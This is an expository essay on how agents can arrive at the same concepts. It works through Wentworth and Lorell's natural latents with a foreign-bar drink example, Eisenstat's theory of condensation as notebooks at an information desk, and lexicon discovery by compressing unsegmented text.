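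## Ordering an unnamed drink: when the shared part is unique

Shortest descriptions can divide the same information in many ways, yet people who have never met usually agree on which things are of the same kind. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. They infer that a baby has mostly worked out what the word could refer to before hearing it.

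They also tell a story about a customer in a foreign bar and a bartender who has never met him. Both are Solomonoff predictors, ideal reasoners that look for the shortest programs behind what they observe. The customer points at somebody's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a drawing on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and he gets the drink he expected. This could easily have gone wrong. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by strength, the customer might ask for something blue and get something pink with the same alcohol content. A gesture carries too little information to rule out every such mismatch, so the two must already have sorted the drinks the same way.

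The earlier cases compared two agents' world models. In the bar example, each agent compares glasses, and the question is whether both agents find the same common part in them.

### Two conditions on a common part

Let the strings x₁ to xₙ describe the glasses that both agents see. A latent is a string Λ posited to explain what the glasses have in common. Each glass also has a string φᵢ with its own details, and the machine computes xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

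- **Mediation:** Λ and the details of all the glasses, taken together, are within ε bits of the shortest strings that produce every glass in this way.
- **Redundancy:** for each glass taken alone, Λ and some string of details are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that glass.

Mediation requires Λ to contain everything that any two glasses share, because otherwise the details of both glasses would have to repeat it. Redundancy limits Λ to what every glass contains, because anything else would lengthen the description of a glass that lacks it.

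These conditions closely match the ones for a shared component. Mediation corresponds to the proposal's original formula, and redundancy to the repair that ruled out padding.

Suppose four glasses of vodka share a 2,000-bit recipe, and each needs another 1,000 bits for its own details, such as the exact level of the liquid and the scratches on the rim. The shortest description of all four takes 6,000 bits, and the shortest description of one takes 3,000.

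| What Λ contains | All four glasses through Λ | The costliest single glass through Λ | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 | 3,000 | Redundancy |
| Half the recipe | 9,000 | 3,000 | Redundancy |
| The recipe | 6,000 | 3,000 | Both |
| The recipe and one glass's details | 6,000 | 4,000 | Mediation |
| All four glasses | 6,000 | 6,000 | Mediation |

The first and last rows are trivial solutions that always exist. An empty Λ leaves each glass with its own complete description, and if Λ contains the whole collection, a number is enough to pick out each glass.

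### Why two natural latents must agree

Suppose the customer finds a natural latent Λ and the bartender finds another, Λ′, which contains 300 bits that Λ lacks. By redundancy, every glass contains those 300 bits, so a description of the glasses through Λ has to repeat them in the details of each glass. Even with two glasses, this makes the description 300 bits too long, so Λ fails mediation. The same argument works with the latents exchanged, so each contains almost everything in the other.

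*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof for probabilities and notes that it works almost unchanged for Kolmogorov complexity. The idea is that, once Λ is known, the information that x₁ and x₂ still share is at least

K(Λ′|Λ) − K(Λ′|x₁) − K(Λ′|x₂),

up to the usual logarithmic errors. Mediation makes the shared information about zero, and redundancy makes the two subtracted terms about zero. What remains is K(Λ′|Λ), the length of the shortest program that computes the bartender's latent from the customer's, so it must also be about zero.

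The full bound on K(Λ′|Λ) is O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)), where x is the whole collection. The first two terms are the slack in the two conditions. The third is the usual logarithmic error, about 14 bits for a collection of 14,000 bits. The bound holds only up to a constant factor. Numbering the glasses adds roughly n log n bits for n glasses, which matters little if each glass has a long description. If the agents use different machines, ε and ε′ also include the bits needed to simulate one machine on the other. The theorem is therefore informative about a 2,000-bit recipe but barely informative about a 20-bit concept.

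In a bar that serves only vodka, this is nearly enough to explain why the order succeeds. The bartender makes a new glass by combining Λ′ with fresh random details. Because a short program turns Λ into Λ′, the customer can describe the new glass almost as briefly as the bartender can, whereas a giraffe would need a far longer description.

But a description of nearly the expected length can belong to the wrong drink. Suppose the customer's latent specifies salt on the rim, while the bartender's specifies salt before midnight and sugar afterwards. Everyone has seen only glasses from before midnight. The extra clause takes perhaps 20 bits, so both latents meet the conditions if the slack is at least that large, and a short program translates between them. At one o'clock the customer gets sugar, which is the wrong drink even though the glass takes only about 20 bits more to describe than the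 customer expected, out of 3,000.

This is Goodman's riddle again, and requiring the very shortest latent wouldn't solve it. The choice of machine determines which latent is shortest, as it did with green and grue, and the theorem's error terms are as large as the midnight clause.

### Several kinds of drink

Now suppose the room has eight glasses. Glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one recipe, 3 and 4 share a second, and 6 and 8 share a third. Each recipe takes 2,000 bits, each glass has 1,000 bits of details, and no recipe carries information about another. The shortest description of the room takes 6,000 bits for the recipes and 8,000 for the details, or 14,000 bits in total.

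Both agents look for a way to sort the glasses into groups so that each group has its own nonempty natural latent and the groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique. Glasses in the same group share information because they all contain that group's latent, and glasses in different groups share none, so anyone can recover the groups by checking which pairs of glasses share information. The uniqueness theorem then applies within each group. When the customer points at glass 7, the bartender finds it in the first group and makes another drink from that group's latent.

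This works only for a kind of drink that is in at least two glasses. If only one glass in the room contains absinthe, any part of its description meets both conditions, so we can't use them to tell the recipe from the scratches on the rim.

This argument answers the part of the objection about ties, as long as a natural latent exists. A common piece padded with one glass's details fails redundancy, and a piece that leaves out much of the recipe fails mediation. All pieces that pass both tests contain the same information, up to a short translation. But the theorem doesn't determine how that information is divided, so one agent can store a recipe as ingredients and method while another stores the ingredients and the XOR of ingredients and method. This makes no difference to a customer who wants the whole drink, but one who asks for the same method with other ingredients needs the bartender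 to have divided the recipe into ingredients and method.

Natural latents also needn't exist. The line and the point have none, because no string holds what they share. Making every glass from one recipe doesn't guarantee a natural latent either. If a machine makes each glass by XORing the recipe with fresh random bits, no single glass reveals the recipe, and any two glasses look unrelated.

### A maker's mark on every glass

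Suppose the same company made all eight glasses and etched the same random 500-bit mark on each. Each glass now takes 3,500 bits to describe, and the room takes 14,500.

The mark becomes part of every drink's latent, so the natural latent for vodka now includes information about the glass. With the mark in the latent, the four glasses in the first group take 6,500 bits together (2,500 for the recipe and the mark, and 4,000 for the details). With the recipe alone as the latent, each glass needs its own copy of the mark, and the total is 8,000 bits.

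The mark also merges the groups into one candidate group of eight, because every glass shares at least 500 bits with every other. That group has no natural latent. With the mark alone as the latent, the room takes 24,500 bits instead of 14,500, which violates mediation. With the mark and all three recipes, a single glass takes 7,500 bits instead of 3,500, which violates redundancy. No latent can satisfy both conditions, because redundancy limits it to what glasses of different drinks have in common, while mediation requires it to contain each recipe.

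Ordinary drinks have the same problem as this artificial example. A gin and tonic and a vodka and tonic both contain tonic, and nearly every drink is a cold liquid in a glass. Ignoring overlaps of up to 600 bits would restore the three groups, but someone would have to know about the mark to choose that threshold. It would still merge the two tonic drinks if describing the tonic took 800 bits. The theory of condensation deals with such overlaps by allowing a separate latent for each set of things that share something.

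### Conditioning on what both agents know

Wentworth and Lorell's main explanation for why such simple structures would occur in a complicated world is background knowledge. They give the machine a database of other things that the agents know and expect each other to know. If the database contains the mark, each glass needs only a pointer to it, perhaps ten bits long. Pairs of different drinks then share almost nothing, and the three groups separate again.

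This reply works better here than the similar one did for strawberries, which dropped out of the comparison once the background included an encyclopedia. The customer has never come across this drink, so its recipe isn't shared background and stays in the comparison, while water, ice and familiar glassware drop out. But when a regular orders the local beer, both people already know the recipe, so it drops out as the strawberries did.

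It also works only if both agents know the mark. If one is a foreigner who has never seen it, neither may condition on it. They could instead remove whatever all eight glasses have in common and then sort what remains. In this bar that removes exactly the mark, but in the bar that serves only vodka it removes the vodka.

The agents also have to agree on which background to use. Wentworth and Lorell's best guess is that natural latents organize most of the background too, so agents can coordinate on it in the same way. That may be true, but finding those latents would again require conditioning on something, and there is no theorem establishing where the process starts.

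In a final variation, the categories stay intact, but only the vodka glasses carry the mark, and it isn't in the background. The three groups are independent, every condition holds, and both agents find the same 2,500-bit latent for vodka, including 500 bits for the mark. If the bar runs out of marked glasses, the bartender has to know that those 500 bits don't matter and the other 2,000 do in order to serve the customer properly. That depends on what the customer wants, which is not in the description of any glass.

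Reference is less of a problem here than in Twin Earth, because the customer and the bartender are looking at the same object. The gesture and the light from the glass connect both latents to that object. But the theorem doesn't supply this connection or settle whether "one of those" means the drink or the drink in that company's glass.

### One room, seen alike and already divided

The theorem also assumes that both agents observe the same strings, and the sorting into groups can depend heavily on a single string. Suppose the bartender has noticed a ninth glass, in which somebody mixed the first two drinks. That glass shares information with both groups, so it connects them. The customer, who saw only the other eight glasses, finds three kinds of drink, while the bartender finds one kind with a natural latent and a merged group without one. Misplacing an ordinary glass does less harm, because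 any two glasses of a kind are enough to determine that kind's latent. Wentworth and Lorell say they haven't worked out how approximation affects the uniqueness of the groups.

By their own account, the most egregious simplification is that the room comes already divided into drinks. Suppose another agent divides it down the middle instead, with glasses 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the left and the others on the right. Each half contains all three recipes, and nothing else links the halves. Together the recipes, at 6,000 bits, form a natural latent over the two halves, and by the theorem it is unique. Under the same rules, an agent that divides the room into glasses finds three concepts, while an agent that divides it into halves finds only one.

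### The version with probabilities

In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell replace strings with random variables. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Mediation now means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Redundancy means that either observable alone determines the latent, leaving it with an entropy (the average number of bits still needed to specify it) of at most ε. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature very nearly meets both conditions, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and chunks that are far enough apart share no other information.

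An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common quantity and are independent once its value is known. The first condition is the block structure that was the exception to Gács and Körner's theorem, and the second requires the two readings to be independent within each block.

The paper's first theorem is that any latent that meets mediation determines any latent that meets redundancy. If the mediation error is ε₁ and each redundancy error is at most ε₂, the remaining uncertainty about the second latent is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), then flips it 1,000 more times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. The second batch almost always reveals the median of the first unless the coin is nearly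 fair, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, which is ε₂. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The paper's second theorem is the stronger result that these are the most general conditions that guarantee translation. Suppose Alice's latent meets mediation. It is then a function of every latent Bob could use that also meets mediation if and only if it is a natural latent. The first theorem proves the "if" direction. For the converse, X₁ itself makes X₁ and X₂ independent, since X₂ can reveal nothing more about X₁ once X₁ is known. The same is true of X₂. Bob could therefore use a copy of either one as his latent, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

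The proof is correct, but it relies on a strange Bob who memorizes one observation and explains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints". If Alice knows that Bob doesn't work like this, she may need only weaker conditions. The example also shows how little translatability requires of Bob. One can calculate a gas's temperature from a complete video of half the gas, so the video contains the temperature in this sense, but it has no concept of temperature.

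### Latents that the data don't settle

Many useful latents fail the strict form of redundancy. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature of a room affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goosebumps. The two are independent given the temperature, and you can learn from the mirror nearly everything about the temperature that helps predict the goosebumps, but not the exact temperature. Such a latent is called stochastic, while a deterministic latent is one that each observable determines up to a small error.

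The distinction matters for translation because a stochastic latent can contain extra noise. If Alice and Bob each added their own coin tosses to a natural latent, neither could compute the other's latent exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives uniqueness for deterministic latents. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier paper of theirs mediocre, mainly because it used stochastic latents and needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

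Removing the noise from an exact stochastic natural latent leaves a deterministic one. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of the approximate version of this result. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they found a fatal flaw in the proof while trying to improve its bound. They still believed the result was true. In their numerical searches over small distributions, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never reliably more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

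In August 2026 Lorell proved them right for any two observables with finitely many values, in a computer-checked proof written with the help of language models. The best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and the smallest possible factor is at least 1.948. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. If the stochastic error is 0.1 bits, the bound is 9.6 bits, which is useless for something as simple as a foggy mirror.

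### Agents that almost agree

The probabilistic theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can happen when their predictions differ slightly. In its example, a cable takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it delivers them unchanged, and Bob is almost certain that it delivers unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50.

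Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either of the other's view. Alice has a natural latent consisting of the whole million-bit message, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty, with an equally small error. So no bound based on this divergence can ensure that agents with similar predictions have similar natural latents.

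The essay's partial remedy is to build each agent's latent by resampling, drawing a fresh value of each observable given the others. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. The general bound for this method is weak and gets worse as the number of observables grows.

Some commenters doubt that the instability is a fault. One argues that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up the brain. This seems reasonable, and the cable example supports it. Once Alice and Bob have compared a single message at both ends, the evidence outweighs their 50-bit disagreement many thousands of times over, and both know whether the cable works. The mixed-drink example is harder to dismiss, because the agent who has seen more of the room loses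 the categories.

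## Storing information for lookup: the theory of condensation

The proposals so far rank descriptions by length. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation ranks them by how much of the description someone has to read to answer each set of questions. In *Condensation*, Demski illustrates this with an information desk. The clerks know none of the answers, so they look everything up in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. Only the amount of text in the fetched notebooks counts against the system, not the shelf space or the time the clerk spends thinking.

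Suppose one question requires 500 pages on fluid mechanics and another requires 400 pages on population dynamics. Both also require the same 300 pages on differential equations. The table shows how many pages the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| A notebook for each question, with the equations copied into both | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
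| The equations in a third notebook, tagged with both questions | 800 | 700 | 1,200 |

The desk stores 1,200 pages whether they are in one notebook or three, so total length gives no reason to prefer three. Minimizing the work of fetching favours three notebooks, one of which holds only the shared material.

This result depends on guests asking several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, copying the equations into both notebooks would not add any reading. Demski finds the assumption hard to justify except by its results, because two questions can always be phrased as one longer question. The tags are open to a similar doubt, since a general instruction booklet could tell the clerk which notebooks to fetch. But without these rules, the best arrangement is to compress the answer to each question separately, and nothing shared ever gets its own notebook. Demski suggests penalizing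 storage as well as reading, which might produce shared notebooks without the artificial rules, but nobody has worked out that theory yet.

### Two ways to count the reading

The notebooks illustrate a version of the theory for strings and programs, while Eisenstat's original uses random variables. In the original, the answers correspond to given variables, or givens, and the notebooks to latents. The tags correspond to the contribution relation, which specifies which latents help determine which givens. Demski's later essay *condensation and relevance* compares it to a library's card catalogue.

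The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it. If two latents contribute to exactly the same givens, they are merged, so each set of givens has at most one latent. Ten givens allow 1,023 latents, though most are usually empty. The latent that contributes to every given is called the top, and those that contribute to only one are called bottoms. If the givens are flips of one biased coin, the top is the bias, and each bottom holds the remaining information about one flip.

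Write Y_T for the latent with the set of tags T, and H for entropy. To answer a set of questions Q, the clerk reads every Y_T for which T and Q have a question in common. There are two ways to add up the cost:

- The simple score is the sum of H(Y_T) over the latents the clerk reads.
- The conditioned score is the sum of H(Y_T | the latents above Y_T), where a latent is above Y_T if it has all of Y_T's tags and at least one more.

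The conditioned score takes into account that a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluids always fetches the one on differential equations too. The fluids notebook can therefore be shorter, because it doesn't need to repeat the material on equations. The conditioned score is never higher than the simple score, and neither can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, because the clerk has to read at least as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

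A perfect condensation is the best possible arrangement for each set of questions, so it doesn't matter how often each set is asked. If no arrangement is perfect, the choice between two imperfect ones may depend on which questions are common.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

The scores can differ between models that compress the same data about equally well. Suppose 36 points in a plane form four clusters of nine, and the clusters fall into two groups, with clusters in the same group near each other. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. The givens are the positions of the points.

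Suppose, using invented figures, that the centre of each group takes 6 bits. The centre of a cluster then takes 4 bits if we know its group's centre and just over 6 if we don't, so we use 4 in the conditioned score. The common shape takes 1.6 bits because there are three possibilities. Each point takes another 8 bits to place within its cluster.

One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, much as language models predict text. Another is a neural network trained to turn a single random vector into all 36 points at once, as some image generators do. A third uses the cluster parameters, with separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres, the shape and each point's own position. The table compares the three models' conditioned scores with the minimum, the joint entropy.

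| Question | Minimum | Sequence | Single vector | Cluster parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is point 1? | 12 | 12 | 310 | 20 |
| Where is point 36? | 12 | 310 | 310 | 20 |
| Where are the last nine points? | 79 | 310 | 310 | 84 |
| Where are all the points? | 310 | 310 | 310 | 318 |

The cluster parameters have the longest total length, by 8 bits. The sequential model is perfect for the question about the first point, but the random choice behind each point affects every later point, so placing the last one requires reading all the choices. The single vector contributes to everything, so answering any question requires reading the whole vector. Only the cluster parameters keep the amount read close to the minimum for most sets of questions.

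Their remaining excess arises because the clerk reads more information than the answer reveals. To place point 36, the clerk reads the centre of its group, the centre of its cluster and the shape. Someone who knows only the point's position can't work these out exactly, and the 8 bits of excess measure the remaining uncertainty. The excess per point is smaller when the question covers a whole cluster, because nine points together reveal most of the cluster's parameters.

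### When a perfect condensation exists

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. Each latent must be a function of any single given that it contributes to, so one example is enough to recover it. Each latent must also carry no information about any other latent, except those below it, once we know the latents above it.

The etched glasses from the bar meet both conditions, even though their shared mark merged them into a group with no natural latent. Condensation puts the 500-bit mark in the top, each 2,000-bit recipe in a latent tagged with the glasses that contain it, and each glass's 1,000 bits of detail in a bottom. Questions then require only the minimum reading, which is 500 + 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,500 bits for one glass and 6,500 bits for two glasses holding different drinks.

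The ninth glass, in which somebody mixed the first two drinks, also causes fewer problems here. As long as both recipes can be worked out from the mixture, each recipe's latent only gains a tag. The bartender who has seen the mixture then still has three separate recipes, instead of having two of them merged into one group.

The line and the point cannot be perfectly condensed, because that would require a string that each determines on its own and that contains all the information they share.

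The XOR strings are another counterexample if the desk has to give out all three. Let the answers be a, b and c, each 1,000 bits long, where c is the XOR of a and b. A latent tagged with both a and b would have to be computable from either one, but a and b are independent, so it would be empty. The same is true of the other pairs. Each answer therefore needs its own notebook, and a guest who asks for all three has to read 3,000 bits when 2,000 would be enough. Demski attributes the general problem to negative interaction information. Here, a and b share no information by themselves but share 1,000 bits once c is known. If guests ask only for a and b, the problem disappears, and counting the bits they have to read breaks the earlier tie in favour of storing those two.

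### What two good condensations have in common

Suppose two agents find perfect condensations of the same givens. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem guarantees that, for each set of tags, the first agent's bundle (its latent with those tags and all the latents above it) determines the second agent's latent with the same tags, and vice versa. Corresponding bundles therefore contain the same information, and the theory treats the whole bundle, rather than a single latent, as the concept.

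Individual latents needn't match, as Goodman's stones can show. Suppose three questions about 1,000 stones all depend on whether people first examined each stone before or after time t, and two of them also depend on the stones' colours. The colours and dates are random and independent. Both agents record the dates in a notebook with all three tags. In a second notebook of 1,000 bits, one agent records which stones are green and the other records which are grue. The two arrangements have the same scores, and neither second notebook alone gives any information about the other. With the dates, though, either agent can compute the other's second notebook. A question that needs only the colours would again break the tie in favour of green.

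Natural latents are the special case with only one shared latent. There is nothing above it, so the bundle contains only that latent, and two agents' latents must match directly. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's result that a natural latent is both the smallest latent that meets the mediation condition and the largest that meets the redundancy condition.

For imperfect condensations, the theorem bounds how uncertain one agent's latent remains given a bundle of the other's latents. The bundle may have to be larger than before, because the second agent may have put some of the relevant information in neighbouring latents. The bound loosens as the latents depend more on one another in ways that the tags don't reflect.

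### Tricks in the version for programs

The version for programs is closer to the original proposal, and it has its own loopholes. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen describes a main program that can look up strings in a list. The program has to output a set of observations, each with its location, such as the colour of a pixel together with its coordinates. To score some of the observations, one deletes as many strings from the list as possible while the program still gets those observations right. The score is the total length of the main program and the remaining strings. The program may be wrong elsewhere in the picture, but it can't output two colours for the same place.

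For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the list would ideally contain a string for the general idea of a red square, one for each particular square and one for the background colour. A question about a single red pixel scores badly, because the program needs both the general string and a particular one to produce that pixel. All the pixels of a square need exactly the same strings, so a question about the whole square is close to the minimum. The scores favour a string for red squares even though the questions are only about pixels.

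Kaarel Hänni noticed that a program can store information in the list itself. Suppose the list has 1,024 items and the program needs the number 700. Storing the number directly takes ten bits, but one can instead add a single bit to the 700th item and have the program look for the item that is too long. The position of that one extra bit encodes the ten-bit number. This is the kind of programming trick described in the objection to the proposal, because the saving has nothing to do with what the strings describe.

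Gillen patches this by assuming that the computer manages the list's layout automatically, while counting the data it needs for this, such as each item's length, as part of the main program. The main program then has to record which item has an unusual length. That takes about ten bits, so the trick no longer saves anything.

Condensation also has difficulty with regularities that save less than one bit per string. In a random string of 1,000 bits in which 70 per cent are ones, each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, so the shortest description takes about 881 bits. The natural condensation would have a top that records the 70 per cent and a separate string for each bit. But a string that distinguishes a one from a zero must be at least one bit long, so the separate strings would take 1,000 bits in total, even with the 70 per cent known.

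The best-scoring list therefore either leaves out the 70 per cent and stores the bits as they are, or combines the bits into groups of, say, 100, each of which takes about 90 bits to describe. Grouping makes the regularity useful, but the groups correspond to nothing in the data, and answering a question about a single bit requires reading a whole group. *condensation and relevance* makes the same point about a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99999. Treating a run of several flips as one given recovers the coin's bias, but Demski calls this a blemish because it brings back the pressure to lump things together that condensation was meant to remove.

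Eisenstat suggests having the top assign probabilities to the possible contents of the other strings. A string with probability p then counts as −log₂ p bits, whatever its actual length. In the example, each 1 counts as 0.51 bits and each 0 as 1.74, for a total of 881, plus a few bits in the top to record the 70 per cent. The bits stay separate, and recording the regularity saves more bits than it takes. Gillen sees this as an extension of the patch, because recording a string's length amounts to treating all strings of that length as equally likely, and Eisenstat's version also allows unequal probabilities. However, it is harder to look at an example and work out which strings would score well. Gillen also thinks this version is usually unnecessary, since most useful concepts are longer than a bit.

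Demski reaches a similar idea through alphabets in which some symbols count as more bits than others. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the binary codes 0, 10 and 11 give each day its own symbols and waste no bits. If all three kinds of weather are equally common, any binary code wastes bits unless it encodes several days together. An alphabet of three symbols that count as 1.58 bits each avoids this waste while still giving each day its own symbol.

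Neither repair deals with searches, because neither counts how much thinking the clerk does. Demski gives this neglect of computation as one reason why condensation isn't a very good model of cognition.

### Almost perfect condensation

Many ordinary latents cannot meet the standard for perfection. Suppose somebody draws a coin from a bag in which 32 biases, spread evenly from 0 to 1, are equally common, and flips it a million times. Specifying the bias takes five bits. Reading the bias and then one flip takes 5.7 bits on average, but the result of one flip contains only one bit of information. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so the top that Demski uses to illustrate the theory scores poorly on the smallest questions.

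In 2026 Eisenstat introduced a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which has three requirements:

- There are not too many latents.
- Anyone who knows enough of the givens that a latent contributes to can recover the latent almost exactly. This is the reconstruction condition, and "enough" means more than some fixed number.
- Take two collections of latents, each of which contains everything above its own members. Once we know the latents that are in both, the two collections carry almost no information about each other. This is the Markov condition.

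The coin qualifies if the fixed number is, say, ten thousand flips, which almost always reveal which of the 32 biases it has.

A further property, well-separatedness, makes it possible to match individual latents. It requires that for any two latents, apart from bottoms, one contributes to more than a fixed number of givens that the other doesn't. Eisenstat illustrates almost perfect condensation with biased dice. Each given is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and the latents are the biases. If two dice nearly always appeared in the same sums, it would be hard to tell which was responsible for the high totals.

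If both agents have well-separated condensations, each latent of one agent should correspond to a single latent of the other. If only one agent does, the second agent's latents should fall into groups, with each group corresponding to one latent of the first. If neither does, a small set of one agent's latents should still determine each latent of the other. Eisenstat outlines these results and wants less artificial examples to apply them to.

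Almost perfect condensation is defined without reference to scores, but its conditions limit how far the conditioned score can exceed the minimum. For any set of questions, this excess is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the dependence among the latents that the hierarchy of tags doesn't account for, which the Markov condition limits. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the latents when we know only the answers, which the reconstruction condition limits. In the case of point 36, all 8 bits of excess are of the second kind.

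Low conditioned scores therefore imply both conditions, though not the limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger reconstruction condition, because the current one does not cover questions that involve only a few of a latent's givens, and the conditioned score includes those too. For example, the coin is almost perfectly condensed, but the question about one flip still has an excess of 4.7 bits. If reconstruction does hold for every latent the clerk reads, the excess for n latents is at most n − 1 times the Markov error, plus one reconstruction error for each latent that has no other latent below it in the pile.

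Well-separatedness conflicts with reconstruction when things at slightly different scales overlap. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. Recovering the tree's shape takes many pixels from all over the tree, so the number that counts as "enough" has to be large. But the two latents are well separated only if more than that number of pixels lie outside the branch. This is easy when the branch is a twig, but hard when it makes up half the tree.

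Counting pixels is also a crude measure, because a thousand neighbouring pixels reveal less about the tree's shape than a thousand scattered ones. Eisenstat proposes a version in which the theorist decides which sets of givens count as enough, for example those with a pixel near every part of the tree. This adds another choice, which Eisenstat would find more satisfying if it were itself roughly unique.

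### A random walk with many good summaries

Two agents can both organize a random walk well and still have different main concepts. Suppose a walker starts at zero and takes 1,000 steps, each forward or back at random, and the givens are the positions after each step. One agent stores the position at step 500 and tags it with the whole walk. It then stores the positions at steps 250 and 750, each tagged with its own half, and keeps halving the intervals in this way. A second agent does the same but starts with the position at step 480.

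Given the walker's position at step 500, the later steps are independent of the earlier ones. The first agent's latents therefore satisfy the Markov condition exactly, but so do the second agent's and those from any other choice of cuts. The condition gives no reason to prefer step 500 to step 480.

The two agents' most general latents are related, but neither determines the other. The position at step 500 takes about 5.5 bits to specify with no other information, and about 3.2 bits if we know the position at step 480. The second agent also cuts the walk at steps 496 and 512, several levels further down, and if we know those two positions, the uncertainty falls to just under two bits. So a few of the second agent's latents together provide most of the information in one of the first agent's. This few-to-one match is what we should expect from the theory when neither condensation is well separated.

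The agents in this example can translate between their summaries, at least roughly, but they don't share the concept "where the walker was halfway". Eisenstat expects a similar pattern in physics. Near its critical temperature, a magnet has regions of aligned atoms that contain smaller regions of the same shapes, which contain still smaller ones. Physicists can choose the coarse-grained variables that summarize such a system in more than one way. It is an open question what the objectivity theorem implies about two such choices.

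### Where the questions come from

The theorem also assumes that both agents start with the same questions, or givens. According to *condensation and relevance*, they have to agree only that the questions exist, not on the answers. Demski's example is the readings of scientific instruments, which agents could agree on. But in *Condensation*, Eisenstat deliberately avoids calling the givens observations, because dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. The givens may even be concepts that an agent has already accepted.

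The frame can determine how many concepts the theory finds. As with natural latents, the three recipes stay separate if we divide the room into glasses but merge if we divide it into halves. Both condensations are perfect for their own questions.

If only the vodka glasses carry the maker's mark, the mark and the vodka recipe also stay in one latent, because they have the same tags. Adding the question "Who made the marked glasses?" separates them, because the mark gains a tag the recipe lacks. This division is right for a bartender who has run out of marked glasses, but whoever added the question already knew that makers and drinks are different.

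The theory can return concepts that nobody put into the questions. In the picture of two squares, every question is about a pixel and none mentions a square, and the questions about the 36 points don't mention clusters. Givens supply the boundaries of the smallest pieces, and the data determine which of the many possible sets of tags have anything in them. If both agents have the same camera, assuming that they agree on pixels is a much weaker assumption than assuming that they agree on squares.

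Demski reports that Eisenstat considers John Wentworth's theory too objective, and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation. But the set is correct only for a particular list of questions, so two communities with different interests could each have its own correct set.

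The questions help more with identifying what a component refers to. Suppose a desk answers questions about both high tides and buses. The shared 400-bit routine for finding a period is tagged with both topics, while the information about the moon is tagged only with tides. This improves on program length, which treated the routine like any other shared component, because the tags show that the routine isn't specifically about the sea.

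But they show this only to someone who knows what "high tide" means. If we replaced the questions with numbers, the scores would stay the same and the notebooks would divide in the same way, but nothing would connect any of them to the sea. The duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth would ask the same questions and fill identical notebooks, though one set would be about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

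## Words and phrases found by compressing text

Language allows a check that the earlier cases did not, because readers already know where words begin and end. One can remove the spaces from a text, find its shortest description and count how many of the original words appear in it as units. Children face a similar task, since speech has no gaps between words. *The Unsupervised Acquisition of a Lexicon from Continuous Speech* assumes that, within a suitable class of grammars, the grammar that gives the shortest description is the speakers' own lexicon.

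### A lexicon and a list of references

Brent and Cartwright (1996), in *Distributional regularity and phonotactic constraints are useful for segmentation*, work through three utterances: "doyouseethekitty", "seethekitty" and "doyoulikethekitty". A description of them consists of a lexicon, which spells out each word once and gives it a code, and a list of codes that reproduces the utterances. Its length is roughly the sum of:

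- 3 bits for each word in the lexicon, for a separator and the word's place in the table of codes;
- log₂ P bits for each letter in the lexicon, if the alphabet has P letters;
- log₂(N/n) bits for each reference to a word that occurs n times among N words.

Frequent words therefore get short codes. The table applies the formula to six ways of dividing the utterances, with an alphabet of 26 letters.

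| Division | Lexicon | References | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doyou" and "thekitty" as single words | 106 | 15 | 121 |
| "Thekitty" as a single word | 109 | 22 | 131 |
| The correct words | 112 | 33 | 145 |
| "Yousee" as a single word where it occurs | 143 | 32 | 175 |
| Each utterance as a single word | 216 | 5 | 221 |
| Each letter as a word | 85 | 141 | 226 |

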